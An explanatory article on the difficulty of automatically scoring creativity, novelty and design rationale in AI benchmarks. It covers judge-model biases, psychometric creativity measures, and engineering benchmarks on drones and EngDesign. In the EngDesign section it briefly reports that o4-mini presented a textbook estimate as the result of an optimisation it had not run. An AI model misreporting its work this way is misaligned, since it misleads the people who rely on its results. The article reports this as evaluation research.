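# Why novelty, creativity and design rationale are hard to score automatically in AI benchmarks

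## What a machine needs in order to score an answer

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers and outside testers run a model on the tasks, add up the marks and compare the total with other models' totals. Most benchmarks are scored automatically, without a person reading the answers, mostly because one test run can produce thousands of answers and experts are slow and expensive. Automatic scoring works well for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, but much less well for a machine part, a slogan, a short story or a plan for an experiment, where many different answers could be good and two good ones may have almost nothing in common.

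In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls such tests open-ended. The Network, through which nine countries and the European Union pool their work on testing AI, also warns that once testers decide to automate marking, they come under pressure to measure whatever a machine can mark, and may end up measuring a stand-in for the quality they cared about.

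### Where an automatic score comes from

In practice there are three sources: a reference answer, a constraint check and a judge model.

A reference answer is a stored answer that a program compares with the new one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of 80 questions. One asks for f(2), given the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and a program can check a response for the correct answer, 0. Comparing answers this way works only if somebody knows the right answer in advance and all right answers look alike. Another question in the set asks for an engaging blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Storing a sample post would not help much, since a good post about volcanoes shares few words with a good post about food. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score free text by its overlap with a reference text, but Zheng and colleagues dismissed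 them as ineffective for questions like this one.

A constraint check is a program, calculation or simulation that tests whether a design meets stated requirements. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that runs a project's own tests on a model's repair. The repair passes if the failing tests now succeed and nothing else breaks. The check needs no stored answer, so two quite different repairs can both pass. But somebody must have written down every requirement that matters in a form that a program can test, such as "carries 200 kilograms" rather than "is pleasant to use". A check can also fail good answers. Anthropic describes how its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem, found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but failed the test as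 written. This makes it hard to reward invention with a check, because whoever wrote the check quite likely did not foresee an inventive answer.

A judge model is a language model that grades an answer or picks the better of two, as when a tester asks GPT-4 which of two Hawaii posts is better. Some judge models are vision-language models, which also take images. Testers often supply a rubric, a written list of criteria with the marks each one earns. A judge model will return a mark for almost anything, so the mark is of little use without evidence that it matches the marks of people who know the field. The International Network therefore asks testers to compare automatic scores with human ones on a representative sample. According to RAND, an American research organisation, existing judge models are biased and do not match expert judgement, particularly in specialised scientific work.

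A judge model may also lack an agreed human verdict to match. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. Experts may well disagree about a slogan or a story, and then it is unclear which of them the model should match.

### Novelty, creativity and design rationale

An idea is novel only relative to some body of earlier work. The British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden draws a useful distinction between psychological and historical creativity in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center. An idea is psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, no matter how many others had it before. It is historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody had it before. Boden's example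 in *Creativity in a nutshell* is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is new to her, even though Shakespeare had it first.

Both kinds of novelty are hard to establish by machine. To show that an idea is historically new, a program would have to search everything anyone has published and recognise the same idea in different words. Showing that it is new to its maker would require knowing what the maker had already seen. For a language model, that means its training data, which is enormous and which developers mostly keep private.

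The standard research definition of creativity requires an idea to be both novel and useful. Boden adds a third condition, surprise. Researchers broadly accept the two-part definition, but Kim and Runco point out in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that it is difficult to turn into a scoring rule. Suppose graders mark each part from 0 to 10. Under a plain average, an idea with 10 for novelty and 0 for usefulness scores 5, the same as an idea with 5 for each, even though a useless idea is not creative under the definition. Kim and Runco propose a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the marks. With equal weights, the useless idea scores √(10 × 0) = 0 and the other scores √(5 × 5) = 5. This fixes the problem with averaging, but someone still has to supply the two marks and decide how much each should count in a given field.

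Usefulness is probably harder to score than novelty. Boden noted in a 2010 essay that chemists can often state what they want from a molecule clearly enough for a program to select candidates, whereas people struggle to put their aesthetic values into words, and those values differ between cultures and change over time. She had predicted in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998) that automating the evaluation of new ideas would be harder for AI than generating them.

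Design rationale is the set of reasons behind a design decision, including the alternatives the designer rejected and the trade-offs they accepted. People have recorded it systematically since 1970, when W. R. Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed a notation made up of issues, possible positions on them and arguments for each position. For example, an engineer might build a bicycle frame from steel instead of aluminium because a village mechanic can weld steel, and accept a heavier bicycle in return. A program can check the weight, but whether easy repair was worth the extra weight depends on who will ride the bicycle and where, and another competent engineer could defend the opposite choice. The final decision is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning, so a grader has to assess the argument itself.

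### How psychologists scored creativity before AI

Psychologists faced most of these difficulties decades ago. The psychologist J. P. Guilford devised the alternate uses task, in which people list as many uses as they can for a common object such as a brick. In many of his studies, raters then judged how original, remote and clever the answers were.

Ellis Paul Torrance built on this work with the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which originally had four scales. Fluency is the number of relevant ideas, flexibility the number of different categories they fall into, elaboration the amount of detail, and originality the statistical rarity of an answer. *The impact of physical exercise on convergent and divergent thinking* applies the same four scores to the alternate uses task. For a pen, "writing an essay" and "writing a letter" count as one category, while "drumming on the table" adds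 another. "A door stop" earns no points for elaboration, but a door stop that keeps a door from slamming in a strong wind earns two. An answer earns one point for originality if only 5% of the group gave it, and two if only 1% did.

Rarity is an attractive measure because it reduces originality to counting, but the count depends on the group. *A snapshot of creativity* (Silvia, Martin and Nusbaum, 2009) discusses a stricter rule, in which only an answer that nobody else gave earns a point. Most answers will be unique in a sample of 20 people, but many of them will lose their point if 200 more people are added. Fixed percentage cutoffs reduce the problem, but researchers do not all use the same ones. The scorers in *Placebo can enhance creativity* gave two points to any answer given by fewer than 2% of people, so an answer that 1.5% of people gave would earn two points there and one in the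 exercise study.

A more serious objection to these scores is that people who give more answers also give more rare ones. In the published norms for Torrance's verbal tests, the median correlation between originality and fluency (the number of answers) is 0.88. Silvia, Winterstein and Willse (2008), in *Rejoinder*, conclude that the two scores are interchangeable, which would mean that the originality scale mostly measures how many answers a person gave. They also doubt that the counting is as objective as it looks. Someone has to decide whether "make a brick path" and "make a brick sidewalk" are the same answer, and which answers are too bizarre to count, since scoring on rarity alone would reward nonsense.

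Starting in the late 1970s, Teresa Amabile, a psychologist now at Harvard Business School, developed a method without fixed criteria. Under Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique, a product is creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes the procedure. The judges get no training or definition of creativity, and they can't confer. Each judge sees the products in a different random order and rates them against one another, not against the masterpieces of the field. When researchers use a new kind of task, the judges also rate technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, so that the researchers can check that the creativity ratings don't just measure how well made the products are or how much the judges like them.

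The researchers then calculate how far the judges agree, and usually accept a figure of 0.70 or more. Amabile's original formula for it was

reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. The number of judges matters a great deal here. With ten judges and an average correlation of only 0.2, the formula gives 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71, which passes. With three such judges it gives 0.43. A panel's average can therefore be quite dependable while any single member of it is not, which is worth remembering whenever somebody compares a judge model with one expert.

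Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, found that studies using the consensual assessment technique have had anywhere from two to 134 judges and have used different definitions of an expert. Using the technique in a benchmark would also require people to rate every product, which automatic scoring is meant to avoid. And because the ratings are relative to one batch, a 4 this month is not comparable to a 4 next month.

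### Agreement, and why it is not enough

Researchers who test a judge model usually report how well it agrees with experts, and the plain percentage can mislead. Suppose an expert and a judge model each sort the same 100 ideas into novel and not novel, with these (invented) results:

| | Judge model: novel | Judge model: not novel |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert: novel** | 10 | 10 |
| **Expert: not novel** | 10 | 70 |

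They agree on 80 ideas out of 100, which sounds good. But each of them called only 20 ideas novel. Had they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would both have said "novel" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both "not novel" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), for 68% agreement by luck. Kappa measures the agreement beyond chance as a share of what was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

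A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A grader that labelled every idea "not novel" would also match this expert 80 times out of 100, but its kappa would be 0. In *Placebo can enhance creativity*, the two raters who sorted similar uses into groups agreed 89.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79.

Kappa suits labels, but when raters give scores along a scale, researchers often use a rank correlation, which measures how closely two raters put the same items in the same order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It does not measure whether the raters give similar marks. Cseh and Jeffries cite the example of a judge whose ratings are always two points above a colleague's. The two judges are consistent but disagree on what deserves a given mark, and their rank correlation would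 still be 1. Rank correlation is therefore adequate for a benchmark that only has to rank models, but not for one that has a pass mark.

All of these figures concern reliability, the consistency of a measurement. Validity is whether the score measures the quality it is named after, and a score can be reliable without being valid. Two graders who have never read the patent literature could agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and both wrongly rate a 1920s hinge as novel.

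Hennessey and colleagues argue that in consensual assessment, a product is creative by definition if suitable judges independently agree that it is. This is defensible for human experts, whose shared opinion is arguably what creativity in a field amounts to, but it is harder to defend for judge models. Two runs of one model are hardly independent, and even models from different companies learn from much the same text, so they may well agree because they share a mistake.

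### Judge models and two of their biases

Judge models came into wide use after 2023, when Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers with people's. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But these verdicts were general preferences between chat replies, which are quite different from an expert's view of a design. The paper also documented several biases, two of which matter for nearly every kind of open-ended work.

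Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question, then showed them to judge models in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24%. When the verdicts differed, it was usually because the judge chose whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the order swapped, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the researchers cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". Swapping can also reduce accuracy. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it significantly lowered the accuracy of three judge models, by between 6.5 and 11.1 percentage points,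 on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons.

Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour a longer answer even when it is no better. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original, which made each answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. Those models are long out of date, but *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found both biases in recent vision-language judges, and length bias was the worse of the two.

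The direction of a judge's length bias is less predictable than it used to be. Three of the five judge models in *Judging the Judges* favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly favoured shorter ones, so testers have to measure the bias of the judge they use. They also cannot simply deduct marks for length, because a longer answer may contain more useful content. For example, a design rationale that covers three rejected alternatives will usually be longer than one that covers none. When the shorter answer was truncated, all five models correctly preferred the longer one in 88% to 100% of cases.

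## A drone design question graded at six levels of difficulty

Engineering is a good field for finding the limits of automatic scoring because one subject can supply questions ranging from formulas that students memorise to machines that nobody has designed yet. Neema, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, sort questions about small drones into six levels of difficulty and propose a way of scoring each level. The authors work at P-1 AI, an American company building an AI engineer called Archie. They report no experiments but give an expected answer to every question. Most of these answers hold up when checked, but two of the designs don't meet their own requirements.

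### The six levels

The levels come from Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 classification of educational goals. Neema and colleagues preferred it to models of how professionals mature, such as the Dreyfus model, which has five stages from novice to expert. Those models require observing a person's behaviour over time, whereas Bloom's categories translate fairly easily into separate test questions.

| Level | What the AI has to do | Proposed scoring |
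|---|---|---|
| 1. Remember | Recall formulas, definitions and standards | Lookup tables, knowledge bases, symbolic maths software |
| 2. Understand | Explain the parts of a given design | As for level 1 |
| 3. Apply | Predict how a design, or a change to it, will perform | Calculation or simulation |
| 4. Analyze | Find faults and complete partial designs | Simulation of the repaired design |
| 5. Create | Produce a design from requirements | Constraint checks, simulation, comparison with reference designs |
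| 6. Reflect | Criticise its own methods and assumptions | Experts, with some help from judge models |

At the first three levels, the AI mostly recalls facts or works out how a given design behaves, and physics usually determines the answer. From level 4 upwards, it increasingly has to reason backwards, from a fault to its cause or from requirements to a design. This makes scoring harder, because many designs can meet the same requirements. At level 6, the requirements themselves may be incomplete or in conflict.

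### Questions with one expected answer

Most of the questions up to level 4 concern a delivery drone with four rotors. It weighs 12 kg at takeoff, including 5 kg of cargo, and runs on a 22.2-volt battery. Its propellers are 18 inches across with a pitch of 6 inches, the distance a propeller would advance in one turn if it were screwing through a solid. The motors are rated at 380 Kv, meaning they turn at 380 revolutions per minute (rpm) for each volt with nothing attached.

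One level 1 question asks for the thrust equation of a propeller in still air:

T = C_T × ρ × n² × D⁴

T is the thrust, ρ the air density, n the propeller's revolutions per second and D its diameter. C_T, the thrust coefficient, depends on the propeller's shape. Software can recognise the equation even if the AI writes the terms in a different order. At level 2, the AI has to state the propeller's diameter, pitch and type, all of which are in the design description.

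A level 3 question asks how much the thrust would rise with 20-inch propellers at the same rpm. Since thrust grows with the fourth power of diameter, the calculation is (20/18)⁴ = 1.52, which matches the expected answer of about 52%. This assumes the thrust coefficient stays the same. But a 20-inch propeller with a 6-inch pitch has flatter blades for its size, so the coefficient would probably fall a little. An engineer who allowed for this would give a more accurate figure, but it would be below the reference answer of 52%.

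Another level 3 question has a similar flaw. It asks for the expected rpm of the drone's motor at 22.2 volts, and the expected answer is 380 × 22.2 = 8,436, which is the speed without a propeller. A motor turns more slowly under load, and one of the level 4 questions assumes a loaded speed of 7,500 rpm for the same drone. A program with 8,436 as its reference answer would mark 7,500 wrong. More precise wording would easily fix both problems, so they are only weak evidence against automatic scoring at this level.

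The level 4 question asks why the thrust could be insufficient at 7,500 rpm. The expected answer is that each motor must provide 29.4 newtons (N) of thrust, but the propeller produces only 26.4 N. The requirement is correct, since 12 × 9.81 / 4 = 29.4. The available thrust depends on a coefficient that Neema and colleagues never state. Their figure implies a value of about 0.032. With a coefficient of 0.036, the same propeller would produce 30.1 N and the drone would hover, so an AI that chose this value could reasonably dispute the question.

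Neema and colleagues recognise that a fault can have several correct diagnoses, so they propose applying the AI's suggested repair to a model of the system and simulating the result. This should work well for a shortage of thrust. It is less promising for another of their level 4 questions, about a drone that vibrates at high rpm. The expected answer is an unbalanced propeller or structural resonance, but a worn motor bearing could also cause vibration. A simulation can confirm that replacing the bearing solves the problem only if the model includes a worn bearing.

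### Reference designs that break their own requirements

At level 5 the AI has to design a new four-rotor drone. It must weigh 14 kg at takeoff with a 6 kg payload, hover for at least 12 minutes and draw no more than 22 amps (A) per motor at 22.2 volts. The expected answer combines 340 Kv motors with 20-inch propellers, for a thrust of 34.3 N and a current of 19 to 21 A per motor. The estimated hover time is 12 to 14 minutes with a battery of 12,000 mAh, or 12 amp-hours (Ah).

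The thrust is right, since 14 × 9.81 / 4 = 34.3, and the current is within the limit. The hover time is wrong. Four motors at 19 A draw 76 A in total, and at 21 A they draw 84 A, so the battery lasts:

- at 76 A: 12 / 76 × 60 = 9.5 minutes
- at 84 A: 12 / 84 × 60 = 8.6 minutes

Both figures assume that the pilot drains the battery completely. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an engineering benchmark from another group, gives a 20% battery reserve as an example of sensible design under uncertainty. With that reserve, the drone would hover for less than 8 minutes.

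A charitable reader might take 19 to 21 A as the peak current and assume that hovering needs less. But 34.3 N is exactly the thrust needed to hover, so the current listed beside it is presumably the hovering current. A formula from another of the paper's own answers also supports the shorter time:

hover power = T^1.5 / (η × √(2ρA))

Here T is the total thrust (137 N), η the efficiency (0.7 in that answer), ρ the air density (1.225 kg/m³) and A the area swept by all four propellers (0.81 m²). The result is about 1,630 watts. Allowing for 5% battery losses, as that answer does, the battery supplies 12 × 22.2 × 0.95 = 253 watt-hours, enough for 9.3 minutes.

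The appendix contains another faulty design, for a drone that delivers medical supplies. The drone must fit within a 0.7-metre square and hover for at least 10 minutes. The expected answer has eight 16-inch propellers, stacked in pairs at four corners. A 16-inch propeller is 0.406 metres across, so two side by side need 0.81 metres. The drone could fit only if neighbouring rotors overlapped, perhaps at different heights, but the answer does not mention any overlap.

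The same answer also gives an operating speed of 7,000 to 7,500 rpm, but a 320 Kv motor at 22.2 volts reaches only 7,104 rpm with no propeller attached. It includes no battery capacity to support the claim that the design meets the endurance target. Eight motors drawing the listed 17 to 20 A each would need between 22.7 and 26.7 Ah to run for 10 minutes.

A constraint check would catch the short hover time and the excess width with a few lines of arithmetic, whereas comparison with the reference answer would give full marks to any AI that reproduced these mistakes. A grader looking for 12 Ah would also mark down an AI that proposed a 17 Ah battery for the 14 kg drone, even though the drone would then hover for 12.1 to 13.4 minutes at the same current and meet the target. The larger battery would not necessarily make the drone too heavy. Another of the paper's designs allows 2 kg for a 10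 Ah battery, and at that rate a 17 Ah battery would weigh 3.4 kg, leaving 4.6 kg for the frame, motors and electronics.

Neema and colleagues do propose constraint checks for level 5 as well as comparison with reference designs, but they don't seem to have run the checks on their own answers. This matters more in a large benchmark than in a paper with a handful of examples. They suggest using templates and language models to produce questions in quantity, and in a set of thousands, probably nobody would recalculate each expected answer. An obvious precaution is to require every reference design to pass the check before it is used for grading. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) presents a benchmark that supplies a validated reference design with each task, and *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) brings executable checks to electric power engineering, where assessment had been textual.

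The format of an answer also affects how easily a program can check it. One level 5 question asks for a 9 kg research drone in SysML, a standard notation for describing engineered systems. The expected answer labels the weight, battery capacity and thrust, so a program can find these numbers without interpreting prose. This design does better than the other two when checked with the hover formula, which gives it 11.4 minutes, slightly less than the 12 it lists but more than its requirement of 10. Neema and colleagues expect real evaluations to use such structured files, along with computer-aided design models.

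Some requirements have no number to check. The medical drone must operate silently, for instance, but the question sets no noise limit. Zhou and colleagues go further with a question about an urban delivery drone that should balance range, payload and cost, with no figures for any of them. For the open-ended part of their benchmark, they took 43 problems from modelling competitions and adapted the official rubrics with help from experts. Language models apply the rubrics, and people then review and calibrate every score. Under one rubric, Llama 4 scored 0 for decisions between competing objectives because it did not analyse trade-offs, while GPT-4.1 scored 7.5.

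A copy of an existing drone could pass a constraint check, so passing does not make a design creative. To assess creativity and effectiveness, Neema and colleagues suggest simulation and measures such as Pareto dominance, in which one design is at least as good as another on every objective and better on at least one. Such measures compare performance, so they could rank a familiar drone with a slightly better motor above a new design that still needs work.

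### Judge models with a wrong reference

A judge model that can do arithmetic might detect that the 14 kg drone runs out of power too early, depending partly on its instructions. A grading prompt for maths problems in *VerifyBench* (2025) tells the judge to rely only on the reference answer and not to verify the solution itself. This is sensible if the reference is correct, because it keeps the judge from replacing a good answer with its own mistake.

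In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how strictly judge models follow a reference that they have reason to think is false. They took questions from four factual datasets and replaced the correct reference answers with wrong ones. In one example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann. Each judge then graded two responses, one that matched the false reference and one that matched the original. A judge that followed the reference would accept the first and reject the second.

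GPT-5 graded in line with the false reference in 95.1% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the dataset and the type of replacement. GPT-4o did so in only 49.8% of cases on a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements. Lee and colleagues count following the reference as success, because facts change and a tester may have newer information than the judge. But if the reference is wrong, a judge that follows it more closely gives more wrong marks. GPT-4o's departures from the reference offer little protection either, since the judges that departed from it were relying on knowledge from their training. That knowledge is useful for checking a goalkeeper's name, but probably much less useful for checking a drone that nobody has built. The experiment covered short factual answers, so the percentages may not carry over to engineering designs.

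Testers could leave out the reference and have the judge solve the problem itself, then grade other answers against its solution. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps when the judge's solution is correct. When the solution is wrong, grading gets worse, because the judge may penalise correct answers for not matching it.

### Two explanations for a poor climb

One of the level 6 questions concerns a 5 kg fixed-wing drone. In the scenario, the AI has chosen a motor and propeller for efficient cruising, using the manufacturer's performance data. During test flights at high altitude, the drone climbs poorly and barely has enough thrust to take off. The AI has to explain which of its assumptions may have contributed to these problems.

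The expected answer is that thin air caused the problem. Manufacturers usually publish thrust figures for sea level, and a propeller produces less thrust where the air is less dense. At the density of 0.9 kg/m³ that Neema and colleagues give for 3,000 metres, a propeller at the same rpm would produce 0.9 / 1.225 = 73% of its sea-level thrust. According to the expected answer, the simulation left out changes in altitude, the designer should have tested the full range of flight conditions, and the thrust figures needed correcting for density.

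That diagnosis is sound, but the expected answer omits a second sound diagnosis, that optimising for cruise may have produced the wrong propeller for takeoff. A propeller with fixed blades works best at one combination of airspeed and rpm. Fairly steep blades are efficient in cruise, when air is already flowing quickly towards the propeller. At takeoff the aircraft is almost stationary, so the same blades meet the air at too large an angle and may partly stall, losing thrust. They also load the motor heavily, so it may reach its current limit before it reaches full speed. A drone with such a propeller could climb badly even at sea level. The remedy would be to use flatter blades, which would be less efficient in cruise, or to include a minimum climb thrust in the original requirements.

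Another level 6 answer in the paper supports this explanation. In it, the designer mistakenly applies a single efficiency figure from cruise data to all conditions, even though efficiency varies with the speed of the incoming air. Both causes could have contributed to the failed test flights, and a flight at sea level would help to tell them apart.

Suppose a grader turned the expected answer into a rubric with one mark for each of five points: sea-level data, lower air density, no altitude in the simulation, incomplete testing and no density correction. An engineer who explained the propeller problem perfectly might get only the mark for incomplete testing, while one who restated the point about thin air in five ways would get all five. Adding the propeller to the rubric would fix this case, but the rubric would still miss other explanations, such as cold air at altitude lowering the battery's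 voltage. A judge model could be allowed to credit any sound explanation, but it would then need the expertise to recognize one, which the reference answer was meant to provide.

Neema and colleagues accept that level 6 answers often need human graders. They suggest that a program could score whether an argument is consistent with the design goals, and that testers could give a judge model a list of the gaps in knowledge or reasoning they expect to find. Such a list would help the judge recognise common mistakes, but it is also a kind of reference answer and can be incomplete in the same way.

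It is also doubtful whether the question tests reflection at all. Paul Eremenko, P-1 AI's chief executive and a co-author of the paper, described reflection in a May 2025 Sequoia Capital interview, *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, as awareness of the process one has just used, its limits and where it could have gone wrong. But the AI in the drone question never designed the aircraft and has to explain a failure in an invented history, which is a useful but different skill. A closer test would have the AI design a drone and then criticize its own work, and would compare that criticism with a record of what the AI did.

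### The unsolved part

The first limitation Neema and colleagues list is that open-ended design and trade-offs at levels 5 and 6 still need expert judgement. Simulation and constraint checks can validate part of an answer, but they write that "fully automating the scoring of creativity, novelty, or rationale remains an unsolved challenge". They see judge models as a partial remedy, along with agents as judges, which can use tools and inspect the steps behind an answer, but they say nobody had yet shown that either works for evaluating AI engineers. According to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), the original test of an agent as a judge used 55 AI development tasks, which involve software that a judge can inspect, not physical machines.

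Engineers also have no shared format for subjective reasoning, such as an answer to "Which design is better and why?", so it is hard to ensure that an automatic score follows the considerations an expert would use. Neema and colleagues suggest training a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to predict which answer they would favour. This could reduce the number of answers that experts have to read, but experts would still have to supply the preferences, and the model would learn any prejudice they share along with their knowledge.

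An AI may produce a good design from sound principles or from a rule of thumb that happens to work. Neema and colleagues say graders need a readable record of the intermediate steps to tell the difference, but they don't explain how to obtain a reliable one.

Their last concern is that simple checks miss how some systems behave. A small design change can have a disproportionate effect on structural reliability or control stability. They recommend detailed simulation and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system meets a specification. This is the most straightforward of their remedies, though it only covers properties that somebody has specified.

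Neema and colleagues propose these graders but do not measure how accurate any of them are. They did not run a model on the questions, ask engineers to mark the responses, or calculate agreement between people and machines. Their table of scoring methods is therefore a reasonable but untested plan. Ordinary engineering practice supports it well at the lower levels and much less at the top.

P-1 AI does not appear to have published a follow-up that fills this gap. In the 2025 interview, Eremenko said the company expected to measure Archie's error rate in a pilot later that year. A commentary Eremenko co-wrote for Fortune (2026) recommends giving AI agents and human engineers the same objective skills test, but includes no results. When P-1 AI (2026) announced a $50 million funding round in July, it described Archie as equal to a junior mechanical and electrical engineer but gave no evaluation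 figures.

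## Engineering designs scored by simulation

Neema and colleagues recommended scoring designs by simulation but did not try it on a model's answers. EngDesign, the benchmark that Xingang Guo and colleagues present in *Toward Engineering AGI*, scores designs this way across a wide range of engineering problems. A simulator only measures how a design would behave, so people still have to decide which measurements matter and how much.

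### From a task to a score

EngDesign has 101 tasks in nine fields, including control systems, structures, robotics, analog circuits and operating systems. More than 40 contributors proposed 186 tasks, and reviewers discarded 85 as unclear, infeasible or not really about design. Each remaining task has a description, a 100-point marking scheme, the programs that apply it, and a reference design that meets every requirement. The marking schemes contain 473 separately graded items, an average of about 4.7 per task.

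One task concerns a tank of liquid heated by steam. The AI first has to model how the temperature responds when the steam valve opens, and this part has one right answer. The temperature doesn't change for a delay θ, then approaches its final value along a curve with time constant τ, the time it takes to complete 63.2% of the change. The task states that the temperature completes 28.3% of the change after 23 seconds and 63.2% after 36. On such a curve, those points come τ/3 and τ after the delay ends. The 13 seconds between them are two thirds of τ, so τ is 19.5 seconds and θ is 16.5.

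The AI then designs a controller, the rule that adjusts the valve based on the gap between the actual and desired temperatures. When the desired temperature changes, the actual temperature must settle within 150 seconds and overshoot by no more than 10%. The controller must also meet specified safety margins against instability. Infinitely many controllers meet these requirements.

The AI fills in two fields, one for its reasoning and one for the design, which here consists of the delay, the time constant and the coefficients of the controller. A program extracts the design, runs the simulation and returns a pass or fail, a score out of 100 and a log of the measurements. A design must meet every requirement to pass, but a stable controller that misses some targets still earns part of the 100 points.

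Some tasks look like design tasks but don't require the model to submit a design. In one, the model must arrange material in a cracked plate to keep the highest stress as low as possible while filling at most a quarter of the area. The answer form has fields only for the stress, the fraction filled and whether the layout is symmetric, so the marking program can check those three values but cannot simulate the structure. In a similar task about a beam, OpenAI's o4-mini estimated the beam's flexibility from a textbook formula for solid beams and reported the estimate as the result of an optimisation, though it had not run one.

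### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Guo and colleagues gave 12 models three attempts at each task. OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, 34.38%, compared with 15.68% for GPT-4o. Average scores were higher because they included partial credit, with o4-mini on a high reasoning setting scoring the most, 49.88 out of 100. No model passed any of the five analog circuit tasks. The researchers also let four models revise their designs after seeing their scores and the simulator's log. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of the tasks in a 71-task subset, but the models still failed the analog circuit tasks.

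These models are now well out of date. *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 92 of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 53.2 points when it answered in text alone and 56.9 when it could write and run code. These scores are comparable to the 2025 average of 49.88, not the pass rate, and only approximately, because nine tasks are missing from the newer test.

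Progress on analog circuits has been much faster. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) presents 50 new tasks from 17 chip designers. Each task has between 11 and 2,083 electrical checks. AI agents had two hours per attempt and could run a circuit simulator. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed every check in 117 of its 150 attempts (78%). The rise from zero is too large to dismiss, though it is not an exact measure of progress because the tasks differ from EngDesign's five.

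Meeting engineering requirements is harder than getting a design to run. *SimuVerity* (2026) tests agents on building models in Simulink, a program for simulating machines and control systems as block diagrams. About 69% of attempts produced a model that ran, but only 48% produced one that met the benchmark's basic engineering requirements. Similarly, in *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*, 1,364 of the 1,388 unsuccessful attempts had no recorded rule violation but failed the electrical tests.

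### Nobody marks the reasoning

EngDesign tells models to explain their work step by step, but its grading programs take only the design field as input. Neither the paper nor its appendix describes any grading of the reasoning field. One task, about the control signals of a simple processor, requires models to include detailed explanations in their answers, but the paper does not say whether these earn marks.

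When a simulation scores only the final design, a model's reasoning can affect the score only by changing that design. A model gets full marks for a good design even if its reasoning was faulty, and explaining why it rejected other designs earns it nothing extra. When Guo and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, GPT-4o's average on the openly available tasks fell from 42.89 to 37.50. On one operating system task, however, its score rose from 0 to 80, because with the instruction it had analysed the problem at length and implemented nothing.

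People read three models' reasoning on tasks the models had failed and classified the mistakes. They attributed more than half of the errors to missing domain knowledge or violated constraints. They looked only at failures, so they could not tell how often a model passes for bad reasons. Two of the published diagnoses also appear to be wrong, which shows how hard it is to mark reasoning.

The first concerns a controller. Control engineers write controllers as fractions in a variable s, where multiplying by s means taking the rate of change and dividing by s means adding up over time. In one task, o4-mini correctly derived

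(17.96s + 17.04) / (3.3166s)

and then divided the top and bottom by 3.3166 to get (5.414s + 5.137) / s. Guo and colleagues write that this step alters the controller's gain, and they classify it as a lack of domain knowledge. But dividing the top and bottom of a fraction by the same number does not change its value. Both expressions describe the same controller, and a simulation would give the same result for both, apart from rounding. A program that compared the coefficients with stored ones would see a difference.

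The other diagnosis concerns a wheeled robot that must reach 3 metres per second, climb a 10-degree slope and cruise for 30 minutes. o4-mini proposed a 15 kg robot with 15 cm wheels, a gear ratio of 8 and a 10 watt-hour battery. The published analysis lists three errors and concludes that they caused the design to fail:

- o4-mini included air drag, although the task gave no drag coefficient.
- It slightly overestimated the rolling resistance on the slope.
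- It used a motor speed of 3,056 rpm instead of 4,000.

Correcting the first two errors makes the climb easier, so they can't have caused a failure. The third is not really an error, since 3,056 rpm is the motor's speed when this robot travels at 3 metres per second. With the corrections, the climb takes 2.08 newton-metres of torque at the wheels, and the motor supplies 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The design also comfortably meets the speed and battery requirements. The marking program may have multiplied the torque by the motor's efficiency of 80%, which would leave only 1.92 newton-metres and explain the failure. The task description includes that efficiency but not whether the rated torque already allows for it.

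Both cases suggest that a single expert's reading of a model's reasoning is an unreliable standard for a judge model to match.

### Two controllers that both pass

Even a perfect simulator can leave the choice between two designs open. Take a heater described by 1/(10s + 1), meaning that the temperature approaches its final value with a time constant of 10 seconds and no delay. The controller is K(10s + 1)/s, and the designer chooses K. The factor 10s + 1 cancels out, and if the target rises by one unit, the temperature follows

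temperature = 1 − e^(−Kt)

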